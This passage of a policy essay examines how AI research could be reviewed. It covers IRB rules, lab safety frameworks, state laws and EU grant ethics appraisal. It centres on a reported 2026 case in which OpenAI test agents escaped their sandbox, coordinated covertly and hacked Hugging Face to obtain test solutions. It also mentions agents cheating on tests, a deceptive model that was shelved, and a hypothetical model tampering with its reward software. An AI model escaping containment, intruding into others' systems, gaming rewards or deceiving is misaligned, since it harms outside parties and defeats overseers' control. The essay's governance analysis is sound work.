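The second forecast is often the easiest, at least in outline, because misuses are usually obvious from what a tool can do. Respondents in Kaffee and colleagues' survey readily named misuses of their own work, most often manipulation such as disinformation. How often a misuse will happen is much harder to predict, because it depends on who gets the model, how well its safeguards work and whether criminals already have a cheaper method.

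The third forecast is as difficult in AI as anywhere else. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Whether hospitals end up safer depends on how quickly they install the fixes, which depends on their budgets and staff. AI researchers have no special insight into those, or into a model's effects on wages or elections. The AAUP's doubts about boards that try to predict policy still apply here.

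So the argument from competence is a strong objection to asking AI reviewers to judge a project's total effect on society, but a much weaker objection to asking them whether a model could soon do something dangerous and who might want it to do so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

After training a model, a company still has to decide whether to release it. It can test the model, add safeguards, offer it only to selected customers or withhold it. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also block users or withdraw the model after release.

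But in July 2026, OpenAI's models harmed outsiders during testing. To measure how good the models were at hacking, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to get solutions to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

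Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The models had been working as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

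Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Five days before OpenAI announced its role, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. It later said that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI found that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Another company, Modal Labs, said the agents had reached it too, according to Fortune (2026).

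The damage seems to have been modest, and nobody was hurt, but the timing of the attack matters for review. A checkpoint at release could not have prevented it, because it came from a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had also turned off its usual safeguards because they would have spoiled the test, so this stage of research was in one respect more dangerous than selling the product.

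### Whether an IRB could have considered it

The exclusion clause would not have stopped a board from considering this risk, because the harm came from running the experiment. The agents left the test environment before anyone at OpenAI had applied any knowledge from the test. This was a conduct risk, much like the risk that a gene therapy patient passes a virus on to a nurse.

A board would still have had to deal with the rest of the rule, which refers to risks to subjects, and Hugging Face and its customers were not subjects. But it could have followed SACHRP's advice and considered risks to people outside the study without considering societal effects.

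No ethics board would have seen the project, because OpenAI was testing software with its own money and had no human subjects. That is why review missed the risk, whether or not reviewers can predict the future or judge politics fairly.

The risk also seems to have been fairly easy to foresee. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A prosecutor has an incentive to say this afterward, but there had been warnings. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior by agents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if a model that was good at hacking tried to hack its way out, without needing a theory of society.

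AI models become more dangerous to train and test as they become more capable, so even a reviewer who cares only about conduct risk has to ask how capable a model will be. A questionnaire, by comparison, is no more dangerous to administer when its findings are important.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment means using an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without releasing it to the public. AI companies use new models to write code and run experiments, including experiments for building the next model. Pachocki reports that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining.

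The exclusion clause is hard to apply to capability-advancing AI research. If a company trains a model and then has it write part of the software that monitors the company's other models, a flaw in that software might count as an effect of applying knowledge, because the company is applying what it learned. But the flaw might also count as a conduct risk, because the company is still doing research. The clause's drafters in 1981 assumed that a researcher would find something out and other people would use it later, but inside an AI company a finding can be put to use within an afternoon.

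This also weakens the argument that responsibility belongs to later users, since here the researcher and the user are the same company. The company faces no outside check between research and use like the one a drug company faces before it can sell a drug. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment (whether models reliably do what people intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning that AI should not be left to build better AI by itself.

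### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A company that has published a model's weights can't do this, because other people have copies. Users can also remove many of the safeguards, and the company can't see what they do. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is therefore one of the few research decisions with no later checkpoint.

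Open weights have benefits, as Hugging Face's investigation showed. The company first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. It also kept the stolen credentials off other companies' computers. A reviewer considering GLM-5.2 in advance would probably have listed hackers among its users, but might not have thought of the victim of a hack by another company's AI.

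Rivals also limit later control. If one company holds back a model, others that are some months behind may soon build something similar, and one of them may publish the weights. The first company's restraint then delays others' access to the capability by a few months. That delay can help a lot if people use it to repair vulnerable software, as the companies that found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 presumably hope, but it achieves little if nobody prepares.

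### What the law reaches

Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have begun to add checks on advanced AI, but none of the four laws below requires a company to get permission before it trains a model.

| Law | Research and training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly exempt before release | Mostly outside the Act | Triggers most duties |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | No approval needed | Company must assess catastrophic risks | Company must publish a report |
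| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No approval needed | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No approval needed | Appears similar to California | Similar, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |

Besides its exemptions for research, the EU AI Act makes its duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing the model on the European market. The preamble also leaves out models used purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that brings one of the most powerful models to market must assess serious risks over the model's whole life, which the European Commission takes to begin with the main pretraining run. But a prototype that a company never means to release, such as the one at OpenAI, may escape these duties entirely. The Act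 does cover tests in real-world conditions, though it would be a stretch to apply that phrase to agents that reached the real world by accident.

California's SB 53 goes further on internal use. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

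But the law's definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. Another kind covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face probably met none of these tests.

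New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law adds independent audits. An auditor who can examine a company's internal use of its models would be the closest thing in American law to an outside reviewer of AI research, though audits usually cover what a company has already done.

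Older laws apply after the damage. California's case against OpenAI relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a doctrine that also covers harms such as river pollution. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state objects that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". So a state can sue over research without waiting for a product. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants a court order, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each one. Unless the court finds a very large number of violations, the penalties alone would be small for a company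 of OpenAI's size.

### Most AI research is ordinary

None of this describes the typical AI paper. Most researchers do not train the largest models, and many prove theorems or make medical scans easier to read. At NeurIPS in 2020, 61 percent of accepted papers had only academic authors. Reviewers could flag any paper, but they sent only 13 to the ethics advisers, in a year when the conference accepted almost 1,900. Making every author wait for a review of societal effects would mostly delay harmless work.

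Delay has victims too, although they are harder to identify. If a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients will go undiagnosed during a three-month review. A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of a project per month, d the delay in months, p the chance that the project will cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, and s the share of such harms that reviewers would prevent. Review is worth the wait when

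p × s × H > B × d

In an invented project with B = 10, a three-month review loses 30 through delay. If the chance p of a harm of 10,000 is 1 percent, and reviewers would prevent half of such harms, review is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50, and the wait is justified. If p is 0.1 percent, review is worth only 5. For most AI papers p is close to zero. For the largest training runs, informed people disagree about p by far more than a factor of ten, so the inequality won't settle their argument about review, but they can use it to see that they are arguing about p.

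Large training runs are at least few enough to review individually. OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, about three a year. Even if the company left some out, a committee could spend weeks on each run and still have less work than a busy IRB.

A rule that covered only large training runs would miss some important research, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. Their experiments were tiny by the standards of the leading companies, but the result suggests that routine work such as filtering web pages can advance AI more than a new model design. No reviewer would flag a paper on filtering web pages, and delaying one would be unreasonable. A limit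 on pretraining could also push companies toward other methods. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that they would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Kaffee and colleagues cite further objections to forbidding research from Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope: countries rarely agree on bans and can't easily enforce them, the rules go out of date, and people may use them for parochial ends. The enforcement objection is serious for AI, because a rival abroad can do the research that one country delays.

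How much competition limits what review can achieve depends on the kind of harm. If review leads a company to delay a model that criminals could misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable one four months later, review has postponed the misuse by four months at most, and the public has lost four months of the benefits. But when review prevents an accident during testing, competitors' progress doesn't undo that benefit. If reviewers at OpenAI had insisted on better isolation in July, Hugging Face would have escaped that attack.

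## What review inside AI laboratories should adopt

No law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model, so most research that advances AI capabilities gets only the review that companies set up for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for managing severe risks. All three use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or halt. Typical thresholds include the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon and the ability to do the work of the company's own researchers.

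### Who decides, and when

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether development and deployment can continue. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, only after deciding, but they need those bodies' approval when they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

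OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has adequate safeguards. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

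Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. If a model passes a threshold for speeding up AI research, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases it or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google does not say who belongs to this body. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin.

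| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposal | No review required | No review required | No review required |
| Training run | Covered by general risk decisions | Safeguards required at Critical level | Adequate security for the weights once a model passes a threshold |
| Internal use | Published analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly higher risk | Monitoring of the strongest models when they use tools | Approval for high-risk uses past a research threshold |
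| Release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safeguards required at High level | Assessment before first release |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Unnamed governance body |

As published, all three frameworks mostly start to apply once a capability exists. This is clearest at Google, where a model reaches the first research threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so the company has already done what the threshold is supposed to warn about. The companies may have other procedures that they don't publish. For instance, Anthropic's policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer approve "relevant" development decisions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment.

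OpenAI has a similar problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes one of the company's signs of Critical self-improvement, a fivefold speedup in progress that lasts several months. At that speed, almost three years of ordinary progress would happen in seven months, before the threshold applied. The critique suggests halting when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That would be easier to check, though a model could speed up research without being good at two-month tasks.

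Anthropic uses a lower figure. Its research threshold applies if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times better, a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Unlike Google, Anthropic counts a doubling that it only expects, so in principle it could act on a forecast.

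Applying the threshold in practice would require knowing what caused a speedup, and informed people still disagree about why OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026. Anthropic also clarified in July that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. Its reason is that the steady trend might continue. But under that rule, a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

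### Promises to pause

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have all shown that they can contain the risk.

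Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed this change among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also pointed to costly decisions the company had made anyway, including strict limits on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model.

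Competition is still a poor reason for a company to drop a promise to pause when the danger is an accident in its own laboratory, because preventing the accident would be beneficial even if a rival made progress.

### How internal review has worked

OpenAI's framework already called for safeguards during the development of Critical models when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that, from a reading of the framework, it looked "awfully like" one of the models involved had met the Critical standard for hacking. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but the attack also involved a more capable prototype. The safeguards apply only after someone at the company declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and the model can do damage before then.

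After the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. On August 7 it had determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level. It now wanted stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. These measures were expensive, so the review was more than a formality, but most of them came after the break-in.

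OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

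This is the best evidence that internal reviewers can stop something valuable. It also seems to have delayed the company by weeks rather than years. But the tests came after OpenAI had trained the model, and shelving the release did not by itself stop anyone from using the model inside the company.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside reviewer METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, METR reviewed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to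 the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again concerned automated research. It agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic (2026) had admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. METR has thus twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the August models while rejecting part of the reasoning or evidence behind it. That is reassuring about those models but less so about the next ones, because limited capability stops being a safeguard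 as models improve.

METR had taken on the October review under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, though it can still withhold confidential facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

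Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no. METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they are less persuasive against using it as a critic, since it has published several findings that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic.

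Two employees objected by leaving. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk, which was his personal estimate and not the company's reply. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

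Two resignations are weak evidence of how often the reviews go wrong, because satisfied employees rarely speak publicly. Published complaints about IRBs have the same limitation. But Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI handled safety evidence.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

Internal reviewers can also consider consequences for the company when they should consider consequences for society. In 2020 Google added a check for "sensitive topics" to its review of research papers. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters, which had seen internal documents, described the policy that December in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*.

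A senior manager gave that advice to researchers writing a paper on systems that recommend content, adding that they need not hide the real problems. An earlier draft had mentioned YouTube, but the researchers removed every reference to Google's products. That month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

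These reviewers looked beyond a study's participants, as critics of the exclusion clause want IRBs to do, but they mainly protected Google's interests. A paper on how YouTube might polarize its viewers could help the public even if it hurt the company. Lawyers and publicists aren't the right people to decide whether to publish such research, because their job is to protect their employer.

### What reviewers should be able to refuse

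An AI company should first review conduct risk separately from societal effects. The break-in at Hugging Face was an example of conduct risk, and a committee that must discuss unemployment, elections and network security in one meeting may well neglect network security.

Internal deployment may blur the distinction between conduct risks and societal effects. Reviewers can separate them by asking whether the harm could happen before anyone outside the company makes a decision. An agent that escapes, or a model that writes faulty monitoring software for the company, would then be a conduct risk, while a customer's decision to replace its staff with the model would be a societal effect. Reviewers would treat the risks of internal deployment as conduct risks because the company has no later checkpoint to catch them.

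Reviewers should have a veto over serious conduct risks and over a few downstream harms that nearly everyone considers terrible and nobody could undo. The company should write the list before it sees the proposals. Four entries would cover much of what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong so far:

- testing a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards off;
- letting a model change its own training or monitoring without a person's approval;
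- starting a training run that the company expects to take a model past a severe threshold;
- publishing the weights of a model that has passed one.

A short list keeps reviewers from holding up many harmless projects to find one dangerous one. Vague wording would hold up harmless projects anyway, as it did in the 2025 order on gain-of-function research.

Anthropic objects to detailed advance rules on the grounds that the field is changing too fast for a company to specify which tests and safeguards it will need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. This is a good reason to leave the choice of safeguards open, but not the list of projects that need review. "A model may change its own training" will describe the same kind of project next year, even if the right precautions are different. The company can revise the list every six months, provided that changes never apply to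 proposals already under review. Otherwise it could change the list to exempt a valuable project.

Reviewers should not be able to veto research over disputed social questions. Reviewers' politics seem to have affected decisions in the 1985 hiring experiment and on the 2020 fetal tissue board. Employees of an AI company also have political views, such as on whether cheaper labor or a more persuasive chatbot is good for the country.

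This rule would still let reviewers consider the danger of extinction, even though that danger is also disputed. People who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about how likely it is, not about whether it would be bad. Reviewers can weigh evidence about a disputed fact, such as whether a model could evade its monitors. They should leave alone the questions on which people would still disagree if they knew all the facts.

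Someone still needs to be responsible for those questions. The National Commission assigned them to the university, but the government dropped that role when it wrote the 1981 regulation. An AI company should name a director or trustee who receives every societal concern the reviewers set aside and must answer it in writing within a fixed time. Google's experience suggests this person should not run public relations. The company could still ignore the concerns, but it could not later claim that nobody had raised them.

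### When the reviewers run out of time

A review needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if reviewers miss it. A federal rule held up research on in vitro fertilization for thirteen years because it required approval from a board that had lapsed. AI companies are more likely to stop asking for approval than to wait that long.

OpenAI's new monitoring system is a good example to follow. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default suits a running experiment because losing hours to a false alarm is better than risking an agent getting into another company's computers.

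A company could allow 15 working days to review a proposal. Unlisted projects would never have to wait. If the deadline passed without a decision on a listed project, a named executive and an outside member would have five more days to approve or refuse it. The project would not start automatically, because a lack of response is a poor reason to begin dangerous work. If the two disagreed, the project would not go ahead in its proposed form.

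Deadlines can make reviews worse. Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months, and the company finished one set three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months because it thought rushed testing would produce poorer results. Some tests take longer than three weeks, so reviewers should be able to approve a small first stage while the tests continue. They could also extend the deadline once, if they say in writing what they are waiting for.

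The reviewers must also be in place before the requirement begins, as they were not for gain-of-function research in 2014 and 2025.

### Reasons, appeals and appointments

Reviewers should write down why they approved or refused each listed project, so that others can compare decisions on similar projects. The psychologists found the double standard in 1985 by making this kind of comparison. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds a reason specific to AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so outsiders can't just check that a company followed the standard procedure. They have to see the evidence and judge the argument.

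Companies will object that the reasons contain trade secrets, which is sometimes true. Anthropic's redactions of METR's work show how much a company can withhold on those grounds. But Anthropic also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so it evidently trusts more than a few executives with its secrets. It could give the full record to outside reviewers and publish a shorter one with the decision, the main reason and the conditions. Even a sentence such as "refused because the model could edit its own test scores" would help other laboratories without revealing how the method worked.

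Both refusals and approvals should be open to appeal. The AAUP complained that researchers could not appeal when an IRB refused them. In an AI company, the lack of an appeal against approvals may be a worse problem, because the researchers, executives and investors often all want the project to proceed. At Anthropic, staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Their comments on a draft Risk Report also reach the board and the Trust. But an employee who thinks that the chief executive followed the policy and still made a reckless decision has no formal appeal. Resignation is then one of the few ways to register a serious objection, though Coxon and Robinson may have had other reasons to leave.

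People could use appeals to delay any project they dislike. The company can prevent most of this by limiting appeals to listed projects and allowing one per decision. The people who hear the appeal should not report to whoever made the decision.

The fetal tissue board also showed how much a board's judgments depend on who chooses its members. If the chief executive appoints every reviewer and can dismiss them, they will know which answers the executive wants. Anthropic has partly solved this problem for outside reviewers, whom the Trust must approve. The policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff. It does not bar friends of staff, since the field is so small that doing so might exclude every candidate.

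The company could apply the same idea to its internal committee by letting an outside body choose two of the five members for fixed terms. Outsiders may know less about the company's systems, and they would add to the risk of leaks. But the six METR staff at Anthropic already work with company hardware and internal tools, so these problems seem solvable. Gyges's point about METR is a harder objection, and it applies to any voluntary arrangement. A company that creates independent seats can also abolish them. Publishing the appointment terms would make doing so embarrassing, but only a law could prevent it.

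### A model that improves its own training

Suppose a team proposes a method that lets a model improve its own training. The model would choose new training examples, adjust the software that rewards good answers, train a new version of itself and start again. The team wants to try the method on a small model, then on the company's largest one.

Several things could go wrong. The model might learn to change the reward software so that bad work earns high scores, or it might gain access to computers outside the experiment. If the method worked very well, each version might arrive before anyone had finished testing the last. And if other companies copied it, AI might begin to replace workers sooner, which only some people would welcome.

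Some arithmetic shows why timing matters here. Suppose that the first round takes 14 days and that each round shortens the next by a share r. The total time for n rounds, in days, is then

T = 14 × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

If r is 5 percent, the model will have finished five rounds by day 68. If r is 20 percent, it will have finished fifteen by then, and the last will have taken about 15 hours. Limits on computing power would probably keep the rounds from getting that short. Still, if a company writes a risk report every three to six months, the whole process could happen between two reports and be missed.

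Without review of the proposal, the team would start at once, which is close to what the published frameworks now allow. OpenAI's monitoring might catch the model trying to access a forbidden computer during the run. It would be less likely to catch a reward that the model had corrupted gradually, and nobody would have asked beforehand whether the model should be able to edit the reward. The company would eventually assess the new model's abilities, perhaps after that model had helped build the next one.

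A general board with a veto would consider everything, including jobs and the race between companies. It might notice the danger in the reward software if one of its members understood it. But it might just as easily refuse the project because most members dislike automation, or approve it because most of them own shares in the company. Since the board would also have to review every other proposal, the team and its colleagues working on medical scans could wait months.

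Advisory review would probably work better than either. Stanford's panel found risks that most of its applicants had missed, so a similar panel would probably ask who controls the reward, and the team might well agree to lock it. But if the panel advised waiting until the company had better isolation, and a rival was about to announce a similar method, the team could go ahead anyway.

Under threshold review with a deadline, the proposal matches an entry on the list because the model would change its own training, and the reviewers have 15 working days. They could approve three rounds on the small model if a person approves each change to the reward, the model never sees the tests used to judge it, and it runs without internet access. After three rounds the team would stop and report. A limit on rounds makes more sense than a date because the worry is that the rounds may speed up. If the third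 round took about nine days, r would be close to 20 percent, and the reviewers would want a much stronger case before allowing the method on the largest model. If it took nearly 13 days, they could allow more rounds.

| Review | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Delay before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some misbehavior during the run | Bad design, and rapid gains between reports | None |
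| General board with a veto | Obvious dangers, along with many disputed ones | Technical flaws outside its members' knowledge | Possibly months, for every project |
| Advisory review | Many risks that the team overlooked | A team that declines to wait | Perhaps a few weeks |
| Threshold review with a deadline | Listed dangers, before and between stages | Work that nobody recognizes as listed, and wider social effects | Up to four weeks if listed, otherwise none |

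Threshold review has two weaknesses in this example. First, the small model may behave well and improve slowly while the large one behaves badly and improves quickly, so reviewers should treat the first stage more as a test of the safeguards than as a forecast. Second, the team might describe its method as "automated data cleaning" and never submit it for review. It might even believe that description, since better data has accounted for much of the recent progress in training. The company could have reviewers check a random sample of unlisted projects, just as the 2026 federal policy on pathogens allows random checks of researchers' own statements. A team is more likely to describe its method accurately if it knows someone may read its code.

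## What research funders should adopt

A research funder deals with outsiders, so it can write its conditions into a contract before the work starts and stop paying if the researchers break them. A company, by contrast, can waive the rules it sets for its own staff.

A funder can also decline to support research without forbidding it. If a charity won't pay for a method that lets a model rewrite its own training software, the researchers can look for money elsewhere. This makes a refusal easier to defend than a ban, as long as other money is available, which may not be true where one agency pays for most of a field. For the same reason, funders should attach conditions only to the work they pay for. The 2026 federal policy on pathogens, by contrast, also covers work that others fund.

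Conditions on grants don't affect most frontier AI research, because companies pay for it themselves. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a charity since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost more than $100 million. Funders have more influence over university research, including the methods and datasets that companies later adopt. Governments could attach the same conditions to the time they give researchers on public supercomputers.

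### The European Union's ethics appraisal

The European Union already asks applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research program, about misuse. They fill in a table of ethics issues, which has included AI since 2021, and explain how they will deal with any that apply. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) tells applicants to consider who else might use their results and which risks will outlast the project. For example, a study of weaknesses in airport security could help someone plan an attack. A separate security review covers crime, terrorism and weapons, while the ethics review covers other misuse, such as software that helps people harass a minority.

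Two ethics experts read most of the proposals that scientific evaluators shortlist. They can clear a proposal, clear it on conditions such as appointing an independent adviser, or send it for a fuller assessment if it raises serious or complex issues. According to the European Commission's training slides for these experts, *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), such issues include AI that could significantly harm democracy or the labor market, even through "plausible alternative uses". An American board that followed the exclusion clause would have to ignore most of these harms.

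The Commission does not fund a proposal if the experts still won't clear it after a second assessment, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). The Commission can also reduce or end a grant if the researchers break their obligations.

The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023) reports that 57 percent of eligible proposals raised some ethics issue. Among projects with signed grants, experts had cleared about 90 percent outright and 10 percent with conditions. The figures don't separate misuse from other issues such as privacy. They also can't show how often the Commission refuses proposals, because a refused proposal never receives a signed grant.

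In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) examined 8,482 proposals that evaluators had selected for funding under Horizon 2020, the previous program, between 2016 and 2019. Ethics experts attached conditions to 58 percent of them. In those proposals, the experts found more than twice as many issues as the applicants had, and more than three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering, which include computing. Across all fields, the gaps were largest for work outside the EU and for environmental, health and safety risks, so the study provides little evidence about how well applicants foresee misuse.

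Buljan and colleagues found that refusals on ethical grounds were very rare. Conditions may have caused more delay than refusals did. Researchers with grants from the European Research Council, which funds basic science, had to meet about three quarters of the experts' requirements before signing, while holders of the smaller fellowships could meet nearly all of theirs afterward. The study did not measure how long it took to meet the requirements.

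Reviewers also spent much of their effort on routine matters. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) concluded that data protection was exhausting reviewers' efforts and might be leading to "overkills" in what they required. It suggested taking most data protection matters out of ethics assessment.

Under Horizon Europe, experts still list every issue, but they write special requirements only for the serious or complex ones. The applicants' own promises become part of the grant agreement anyway. This change probably explains much of the fall in conditional clearances from 58 to 10 percent, though the two figures cover different sets of projects. AI funders could also make every applicant's promises binding and save special conditions for the few projects that need them.

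### The American requirement that stalled

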